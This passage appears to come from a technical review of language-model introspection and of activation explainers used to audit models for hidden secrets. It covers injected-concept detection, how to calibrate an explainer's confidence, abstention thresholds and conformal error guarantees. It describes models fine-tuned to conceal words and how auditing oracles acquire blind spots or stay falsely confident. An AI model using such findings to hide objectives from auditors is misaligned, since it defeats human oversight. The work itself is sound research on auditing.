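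Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates. This helps explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying it, since the gates pass on the amount of evidence but little about which concept was injected. Macar and colleagues tested this explanation by setting 200 gates to the values they have when nothing is injected. Detection of real injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse test, they set the gates to their values from an injected run without injecting anything, and the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time.

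They measured identification separately by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The model then named the right concept 58% of the time, and 46% with the gates reset. So resetting the gates removed most of the detection but left most of the ability to name the concept. Detection was best for injections in the middle layers, while identification kept improving for injections towards the last layers.

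Zou and colleagues found a similar division in three smaller models by looking at attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any change, while one or two heads in a later layer mostly determined which token it named. When the researchers replaced the first set's values with those from a clean run, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the location.

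The default "no" appears during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so a "yes" did not indicate whether there was an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning did not fix this. False alarms fell to nearly zero only with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour one answer over another in each pair it is shown.

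Macar and colleagues repeated this step with 5,000 such pairs, and the model's detection rate rose to 14 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained on only the preferred answers, the detection rate ended up 14 points below the false-alarm rate. Training on pairs from any one subject area produced at least a small gap, so the pairs did not need to be about introspection. Macar and colleagues do not fully explain why contrasting preferred and rejected answers helps.

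Post-training also seems to make the default too strong. Assistants learn to refuse certain requests, and refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half of all trials contained an injection, every "yes" from the original model would be right, but 47% of its "no" answers would be wrong, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from a "no". With the direction removed, 10% of the "yes" answers and 28% of the "no" answers would be wrong.

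A default "no" differs from abstention, though it can look like caution. "I do not detect an injected thought" is true as a report of a failed search, but a reader who takes it to mean that no thought was injected will be wrong nearly half the time in this example. "I cannot tell" would have been more accurate, but the tests usually score only yes or no.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

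Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). A linear probe on the activations of two of the models could tell them apart with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was available even though the models did not report it. A model trained specifically for the task was almost perfect.

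One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time, but it was less confident in that answer after a real alteration. Using its confidence to detect alterations gave an AUROC of 0.647. This is a little like the participants whose pupils reacted to a swapped photograph that they later defended. It also suggests that a model's confidence can be worth recording even when its answer is uninformative.

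Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a suppressed signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. But when they applied its output step to activations a few layers before the end, "yes" was far more likely after an injection than without one. The last two or three layers weakened this signal. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an earlier injection raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

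### How much of the content is available

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They gave it a numbered list of nine and measured which number it favoured. With the most helpful of their 24 prompts, it picked "programming" almost every time that was the right answer, "death" 89% of the time and "truth" 86%. It never picked "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$, which is about as much as narrowing nine equally likely options down to three.

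The researchers shuffled the list and the model had to answer with a number, so neither random noise nor a simple urge to say the word could produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept persists after the injection ends, but doubt that the mechanism behind the model's report has access to it. A lingering bias towards programming, for instance, might lead the model to pick that item without detecting that someone had injected the concept. The figure also comes from a layer near the end of the model, where the signal was stronger than in the final output.

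*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, provides better evidence that some models can use the content. Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept exactly in 31% of trials when asked about its thoughts, but in only 3% when given the same injection and a prompt that did not ask about them. If the injection had merely pushed the word into the output, the question should have made little difference. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections with no false alarms, but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts and 8.7% when not asked.

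So detection sometimes uses content but often works without it. How much content a model can report depends on the model, the concept and the prompt, and a high detection rate does not predict it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts that improved detection in the 32B model also tended to improve identification, but they found no significant relation in two larger models.

### Separate confidence in "something" and "what"

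"Yes, I detect a thought about bread" combines two claims, and the probability that both are true is a product. With $r$ for the model's reply,

$$P(\text{bread injected} \mid r) = P(\text{injection} \mid r) \times P(\text{bread} \mid \text{injection}, r)$$

Llama 3.1 405B's reports that a concept had been injected were much more reliable than the names it gave for those concepts. At its best layer, it reported 31.7% of injections and named the right concept for 12.9%, so it named the concept correctly in about 41% of its detections. It had no false alarms in 50 control trials. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 6%, about the highest that this result allows, 84% of its "yes" answers would be right when half the trials contain an injection.

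If the model attached a single confidence of 41% to its reply, the number would be about right for the whole claim, but an auditor might dismiss a detection that was very probably real. If it reported only its confidence in the detection, "bread" would look far more certain than it was. A useful reply would give separate confidences for the detection and the concept, or give only the first and decline to name the concept. Confidence in the concept should also depend on the word, because when Qwen says "apple", the reply is decent evidence of an injection but almost no evidence that the injected concept was apples.

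The same split applies to external explainers, although the studies of gates and carriers looked only at models reporting on themselves. An oracle does not deny by default that an activation contains anything, and asking it "What is the secret word?" presupposes that there is one, much as the opening that Macar and colleagues wrote for Gemma presupposed a detection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows that a correct answer to such a prompt is weak evidence of detection. With a similar opening and a very strong injection, one model ranked the right word first for 93 of 99 concepts and another for 49 of 101. Neither model had to detect anything, because the researchers had already written "Yes" for it.

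An auditor who first asks whether the activation contains a hidden word should therefore record the explainer's confidence in that answer separately. Even then, a confident "yes" may mean only that the activation is unusual. Singh and colleagues' models gave the same answer to a strange prompt as to a real injection, and the auditor can see that a prompt is strange without an explainer.

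## How to measure an explainer's confidence

Explainers don't come with a confidence score, so an auditor has to get one another way, for example by asking the explainer how sure it is or checking whether it gives the same answer twice. To evaluate a score, researchers test it on questions whose answers they already know. A good score is calibrated and ranks right answers above wrong ones, but a score can do well on one of these and fail on the other.

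### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers divide the answers into groups with similar confidence, usually ten. They then compare each group's average confidence, $\text{conf}(b)$, with the share of its answers that are right, $\text{acc}(b)$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0.

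AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

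$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and an explainer that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. An explainer gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, so the Brier score can also be used as a training reward.

Suppose an explainer answers ten questions and gets four right. One method gives every answer a confidence of 40%. All ten answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 40%, so the ECE is 0. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.24.

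Another method gives 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 20% to the other five, which are all wrong. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. It ranks 20 of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly and ties on the other 4, for an AUROC of 22/24, or 0.92. Its Brier score is 0.105.

The constant 40% has the better ECE, but it gives an auditor no reason to discard one answer rather than another. Discarding the answers that the other method rates at 20% removes five of the six errors and no right answers.

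### Confidence in ordinary language models

The usual methods come from research on language models that answer ordinary questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models assigned to each letter. The probabilities from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, matched how often the options were right. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included worked examples.

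The model had to see the answer options because in free text it might write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", which splits the probability of one answer between different wordings. For free-text answers, Kadavath and colleagues therefore showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. Answers that the model rated above 50% likely to be true were right much more often than average, but the ratings were well calibrated only when the prompt included examples.

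A model can also learn to write its confidence as a number. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On problems with several right answers, its calibration error was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 31.1 for a baseline that gave every problem the same confidence, chosen using the training problems.

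On multiplication and division, the constant guess had a lower error than the trained model, 8.5 points against 19.0, even though a constant can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3 happened to be about as accurate on these problems as on the training problems, so the constant was close to GPT-3's average accuracy.

Without special training, models usually state far too much confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. A model's activations often contain a better estimate than the one it writes. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B solve maths problems and trained a linear probe to predict from its activations whether each solution was right. On 200 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among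 five sampled solutions and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average and its right ones 4.87.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines why stated confidence doesn't match accuracy in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations tracked how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. Another direction tracked the confidence it would state. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so the model's stated confidence drew on something almost unrelated to its accuracy. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, related directions pointed partly opposite ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.63.

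Miao and Ungar then steered each model's stated confidence towards a probe's estimate, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 15–36 points to 3–11. The same correction might work on an explainer, but training the probe requires questions with known answers.

The internal signal is not always much better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the model's calibrated output probabilities. Stated confidence can also be informative. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for it.

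An explainer's stated confidence may partly measure its commitment to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. If the same holds for activation oracles, which have learned to answer every question, they should nearly always state high confidence.

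### Five ways to score an oracle's answer

Torrielli and colleagues tested this in their calibration study on the secret-word task. They ran oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, and trained the Qwen3.6-27B oracle themselves. Each model had 20 targets, each hiding a different word. They sent every target 100 messages, recorded activations from the last ten tokens of each message, and asked the oracle about the secret word in three ways. This gave $20 \times 100 \times 3 = 6{,}000$ samples for each method on each oracle.

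The simplest method uses the probability that the oracle gave its own answer. If the answer word has several tokens, the confidence is the product of their probabilities:

$$c = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In agreement sampling, the oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most common answer, $\hat{a}$, counts as its answer, and the confidence is the share of samples that gave it:

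$$c = \frac{\text{number of samples that say } \hat{a}}{20}$$

This partly avoids the problem of multiple wordings, because "moon" and "The word is moon" count as the same answer.

The researchers also asked the oracle, after it had answered, how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. In a variant of this, they asked it to choose among "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high", but ignored its choice and computed the probability of each label. The confidence is the share that goes to "very high":

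$$c = \frac{p(\text{very high})}{\sum_{\text{labels } l} p(l)}$$

Finally, in forced choice, the researchers computed the probability of each of the 20 candidate words as the answer. The most probable candidate is the oracle's answer, and its share of the total is the confidence:

$$c = \frac{p(\hat{a})}{\sum_{\text{candidates } w} p(w)}$$

### What the tests found

The table gives the AUROC for each method, with the ECE in brackets. Agreement sampling uses a temperature of 1, so the oracle draws its answers from its unmodified probabilities.

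| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.92 (0.09) | 0.96 (0.13) |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.72 (0.18) | 0.89 (0.13) |
| Probability of the answer | 0.84 (0.26) | 0.84 (0.13) | 0.67 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.15) |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.81 (0.43) | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.09) |
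| Stated number | 0.52 (0.58) | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.50 (0.78) | 0.53 (0.56) |

The oracles' stated confidence was almost useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave slightly higher numbers to its wrong answers, so an auditor who relied on them would do worse than chance. In two examples where the hidden word was "blue", it gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement sampling gave 75% to the right answer and 10% to the wrong one.

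The label method used almost the same question and got a useful signal from the oracle on all four. The most likely label was "very high" nearly every time, so the oracle's written answer would have revealed little about whether it was right. But the probability of that label was higher when the oracle was right. Similarly, when Ferrara asked models about changes to their own computation, their probabilities contained a signal that did not appear in their written answers.

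Forced choice ranked answers by confidence best on every oracle, and at least 90% of the most confident half were correct. It also raised accuracy at naming the secret words, from 41% in free text to 65% on Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B, from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B and from 43% to 55% on Gemma-3-27B.

The free-text results probably overstate how well these scores would detect invented answers. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, so an auditor with the list could reject any answer that wasn't on it, and that rule would have an AUROC of about 0.99. The results for agreement and answer probability therefore mostly measure how well these scores separate "moon" from a generic word like "secret". They are little evidence about whether the scores can separate "moon" from "ship", or a patient's real name from an invented one. Forced choice is a harder test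 because all its wrong answers are plausible words.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the answer depended on the activation. The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested answered 10 for many different sums. If it answered 10 in all 20 samples for a sum, agreement sampling would give that answer a confidence of 100%.

Torrielli and colleagues tried three more methods that use how an oracle receives activations or samples its answers, but none beat agreement sampling overall. The most natural one added the activation at five different strengths and checked whether the oracle kept giving the same word. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.76 on three oracles, but 0.50 on Gemma-2-9B.

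### Why a list of candidates helps

Suppose the secret word is "tree", and the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.40, "tree" 0.12, the other 19 candidates 0.04 in total, and other words the rest. In free text, the oracle's most likely answer is "secret". Under forced choice, only the 20 candidates count, so the oracle's answer is "tree", with a confidence of 0.12/0.16, or 75%.

Generic words take probability away from the right word, a problem researchers call surface form competition. Drawing more samples does not always solve it. In 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word. Forced choice still found the word in about a quarter of those cases, compared with 5% for random guessing.

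### Choosing a method and a layer

If the auditor can list the possible answers, forced choice is the best of the five methods, with or without labelled examples (targets whose secret the auditor already knows). Otherwise, the best method depends on how many labelled examples the auditor has.

Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement sampling at a temperature of 1 when the auditor has no labelled examples. If a few are available, the auditor can use them to adjust the temperature. At 0.3, the oracles repeated the same answers so often that the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.33 and 0.61. Higher temperatures make the answers vary more, which lowers agreement. The researchers chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on the labelled words. Five words were enough to find a good setting, and the best temperature ranged from 1 to 2. Ten samples worked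 nearly as well as twenty.

With more labelled examples, an auditor can rescale the probability the explainer assigns to its answer to match how often answers with that probability are right. This ranks answers about as well as measuring agreement among twenty answers, but requires only one.

However, rescaling can make any score look calibrated. After the researchers fitted a rescaling on half of their data, the stated numbers had an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.02 on the other half. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, this changed "100" on every answer to roughly 22% on every answer, which is the constant guess from the earlier example. The new number matches the oracle's average accuracy, but the auditor still can't use it to decide which answers to discard because it is the same for all of them.

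Rescaling also works less well on secrets outside the labelled set, which are the ones an auditor wants to find. When the researchers fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE for answer probability on Qwen3-8B was about 0.13, compared with 0.02 when the same words appeared in both halves. Some words are much easier to read than others. With agreement sampling, the Gemma-2-9B oracle named "jump" 63% of the time and never named "wave" or "song".

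Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues report 6% accuracy with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through. They report lower accuracy for the deeper layer elsewhere, 35% in a small test of every layer and 23% in the main results, but the gap is large in every case. For Gemma-2-9B, the word was easiest to read in the first half of the model. For three of the four oracles, the researchers picked the layer with the highest accuracy, which an auditor can do only when the secrets are already known. Someone looking for an unknown objective may have no list of candidates, no labelled examples and no way to know that the layer is wrong.

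All these tests used activation oracles. For an NLA, the nearest equivalent of forced choice is Denamganaï's use of the reconstructor to choose between descriptions. This method did little better than chance, even when the false description had as many as four claims changed.

### When there is nothing to find

All 80 targets in the secret-word tests had a secret word, and the question to the oracle presupposed one. The results therefore show how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones when a right answer exists. An auditor also needs the score to be low when the target has no secret.

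Forced choice is weak here because it always names one of the candidates, even when the target has no secret. Its confidence depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities. In the earlier example, "tree" had a probability of 0.12 and the other candidates had 0.04 in total, so the confidence was 75%. If the target had no secret, the probabilities might be 0.0012 and 0.0004, and the confidence would still be 75%. The total probability of all candidates before the division, 0.16 or 0.0016, might help to tell these cases apart, but surface form competition can also make it small when there is a secret.

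A few such cases can ruin the calibration. Suppose an auditor checks 100 models, half of which have a secret. Forced choice gives an answer with at least 90% confidence for 20 of the models with a secret, and 19 of those answers are right. If it also gives such a confident answer for 10 of the models without a secret, only 19 of its 30 confident answers are right, or 63%.

An oracle asked to choose between two options may pick one even when neither applies, as Jo (2026) found in a small experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so driving is the only sensible answer, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo asked an oracle, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" When given activations from eight unrelated prompts, about subjects such as philosophy and recipes, the oracle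 still answered "drive" 19 times and "walk" 4 times.

When Jo used activations from just before Qwen stated its choice, the oracle said "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), far above the 17% baseline on unrelated text, so "walk" was decent evidence. "Drive" was weak evidence because the oracle defaulted to it on unrelated text. Averaging over both orders of the options, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, would not remove this preference for one word.

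Replacing the forced choice with an open question worked poorly. Jo took activations from 16 runs in which Qwen had just begun to recommend walking, so the answer should have been easy to read. The oracle got 11 right when the question named the two options, and 2 when asked "What answer is this model going to give?"

### Adding "none of these"

One possible remedy, adding "none of these" to the list of candidates, has worked poorly in ordinary language models. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on an activation explainer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 examples. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63% to 29% when "none of the above" replaced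 the right answer.

Many newer models still pick an answer when none of the options is right. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option, warned models that there might be no valid one, and penalised wrong choices. The models still picked an invalid option 10% to 52% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) found rates from 12% to 97.5% in a similar test on eleven models.

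Models can also overuse an option to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true/false questions that the models could mostly answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice questions. How often an explainer picks "none of these" would therefore depend on the question format as well as the activation. Oracles have also had no training examples where "none of these" was the right answer.

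Forced choice scores an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a multi-token answer like "none of these" would start at a disadvantage against a one-token word like "tree". Labeling each option with a letter and scoring only the letter would avoid this.

We could also ask about each candidate separately, for example "Is the secret word 'tree'?" The oracle could then answer "no" to all 20. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on true/false questions, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. Oracles have also been trained on hundreds of thousands of yes/no questions. But they can be biased towards answering "no" whatever the activation contains, as Bauer and colleagues found on sycophancy, so 20 noes would not prove that there is no secret.

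It may be better to correct for these preferences directly, as Jo did with the unrelated prompts. An auditor could run the oracle on activations from models known to have no secret and record the average probability, $\bar{p}(w)$, that it gives each candidate. The score for a candidate on the suspect model's activation $a$ would then be

$$s(w) = \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid a)}{\bar{p}(w)}$$

Suppose the oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.22 on the suspect model and 0.20 on the others, and gives "tree" 0.12 on the suspect model and 0.01 on the others. A forced choice would be "moon". With the correction, "moon" scores 0.1 bits and "tree" scores 3.6. If no candidate scores much above zero, the oracle has found no sign of any of them, and the auditor can record that instead of a word. The comparison models should have had similar fine-tuning without a secret, because fine-tuning alone may change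 the oracle's preferences.

### Confident because of a blind spot

All of these scores come from the explainer's output, so they can miss information that the explainer has learned to leave out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, rather than from the original model as usual. An oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", although one might expect this training to make it especially good at doing so.

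The effect was clearest for targets that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different word, and to 35% for those trained on a target with the same word. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

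Information about the hidden word had reached the oracle. A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and removing the effect of the training from its middle layers partly restored the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that the oracle learned to ignore a word that was present throughout its training. It often gave a high probability to a wrong token instead of becoming unsure. Agreement sampling would probably show high confidence in such cases, and forced choice might too.

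An auditor can reduce this risk by using an oracle trained on the original model, or by comparing several oracles with different training. The auditor can also include known secrets in the tests, although these would reveal a blind spot only for the words they cover.

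## Where to set the threshold for answering

When an explainer's answers come with a confidence score, it can answer if the score is above a chosen threshold and decline otherwise. The best threshold depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the same explainer may need a low threshold in an audit and a high one in an automatic alarm.

### A rule from costs

Suppose a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and declining is worth nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worth on average

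$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. An answer at 90% confidence is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and one at 70% is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $b$. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if $c$ is 19 times $b$, it is 95%. Engineers call this Chow's rule. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject doubtful cases.

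If declining is worth $s$ rather than zero, the threshold becomes $(c+s)/(b+c)$. In an audit, declining at one token may lead the auditor to try another. If that second attempt is worth 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from 80% to 90%. If nobody will look at the case again and a missed finding counts as a loss of 1, then $s = -1$ and the threshold falls to 60%.

The rule also assumes that $p$ is the true probability of being right. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an uncalibrated score puts the threshold in the wrong place, so a pipeline acts on wrong answers or discards useful ones. If answers scored at 80% are right only half the time, each one loses 1.5 on average in the example above. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An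 explainer could similarly require more confidence for its default answers. The oracle Jo tested often answered "drive" even on unrelated text, so "drive" should need a higher score than "walk".

### Coverage and risk

Costs are often hard to put into numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to a human, where it is unclear what price to put on each handover. They use two measurable quantities instead. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the system answers question $x$ and 0 when it declines, and $\ell(x)$ is 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

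$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

The user sets a limit on the risk and looks for the threshold that lets the explainer answer the most questions within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to the cost-based model.

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The curve depends only on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so rescaling the score to improve its calibration does not change it.

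Bauer and colleagues measured two points on such a curve for an activation oracle. They asked it for the secret word ten times at a temperature of 1 and trusted an answer only if at least eight of the ten samples agreed. This filter raised the share of answers that were right from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the time. The table below scales these figures to 1,000 questions, and its last column again uses $b = 1$ and $c = 4$.

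| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 466 | 534 | 0 | −1,670 |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 183 | 11 | 806 | +139 |

The filter removes 523 wrong answers, but it also removes 283 right ones, which is more right answers than it keeps. A user would do better without the filter if a wrong answer harms them less than about half as much as a right one helps them.

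The 94.3% is an average over all the answers that passed the filter. Answers where exactly eight samples agreed are probably right less often than those where all ten did. The cost rule applies to each answer separately, so a user who needs 80% accuracy should check the accuracy of answers just above the threshold, not just the average. The test was also easier than an audit, because every target had a secret word and wrong answers on this task tend to be generic.

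### Guaranteed error rates

A low error rate on a few labelled examples may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. The user chooses a target risk and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and supplies labelled examples. The algorithm tries several thresholds. At each one it counts the errors $k$ among the $m$ answers and finds the highest true error rate $u$ that could plausibly have produced so few:

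$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} u^j (1-u)^{m-j} = \delta$$

In practice, the method divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds it tries, then searches for one that keeps $u$ below the target while answering as often as possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the original classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a 1% target, it still answered for 79% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.9% of those. On ImageNet, a harder photograph dataset, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the photographs. An ImageNet answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five.

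The CIFAR-10 test used about 5,000 labelled pictures to set the threshold, but auditors have far fewer labelled models. When there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^m = \delta$, so it takes 149 correct answers out of 149 to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. The answers must be independent, and answers about the same target are not. Torrielli and colleagues had 6,000 samples per oracle and method, but only 20 targets. If an auditor counts one answer per target, 20 correct answers out of 20 show only that the error rate on new targets is below about 14%.

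Conformal methods offer another kind of guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to free-text answers from Gemini Pro. They sampled several answers to each question and had the model judge which of them matched. The score of an answer is the number of other samples that match it. With $n$ labelled questions and a target error rate $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold $\lambda$ for which

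$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $L_n(\lambda)$ is the share of the labelled questions that the system answers wrongly at threshold $\lambda$. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case on the next question. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 5%, the rule permits at most four wrong answers.

This guarantee covers all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answered only 10 of the 99 questions and got 4 of them wrong, it would meet the 5% target even though 40% of its answers were wrong. An auditor who reads only the answers needs a limit on the error rate among those answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to provide one. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give guarantees both on how often the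 model answers and on how often it is right. In their experiments, 75% of the answers given were correct, which is a large improvement on answering everything but not enough for a user who needs 80%.

### When the audited model is different

These guarantees hold only if the new cases resemble the labelled ones. The conformal methods require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new case with any labelled one would not change the statistics. Auditors can rarely ensure this. Their labelled examples come from models in which researchers planted a known secret, whereas a suspect model acquired its secrets, if it has any, in some other way. The auditor has no labelled examples from the suspect model because the audit is meant to find its secrets.

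A threshold's guaranteed error rate can fail after even a modest change in the data. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, then tested them on a different collection of emails. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model, flagged 2.1%. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% in one direction and none when the collections were swapped, while Claude stayed below 1% both ways. The limit may therefore hold on a new source by luck, but the user can't check whether it does without labels from that source. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in conformal methods that filter false claims out of a language model's text.

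An unfamiliar case doesn't necessarily lower the confidence score. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested a model of molecular properties on molecules with unfamiliar core structures. Whether the model abstained depended more on how much the measured values varied among similar molecules than on how unfamiliar the molecule was. The guarantees were useful only when the labelled examples included molecules of the unfamiliar kind. If explainers behave similarly, they might decline to explain familiar but ambiguous activations and answer confidently on unfamiliar ones.

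A score may still rank questions well on a new dataset when the threshold chosen on the old one no longer works well. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) asked two open models questions about passages, half of which did not contain the answer. They subtracted the models' average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones to get a direction, then scored each new question by how far its activation pointed that way. On questions from the same dataset, this detected 84% of the unanswerable ones for Llama-3-8B and 82% for Gemma-3-12B. On other datasets, the detection rate fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a classifier trained on the same activations. The direction still separated the two groups, but the best threshold was different, and resetting it with labelled examples from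 the new dataset improved the results.

An auditor without such examples can therefore trust the confidence ranking of an explainer's answers more than any fixed cut-off. The auditor can reasonably start with the most confident answer and work down.

### Leads and alarms

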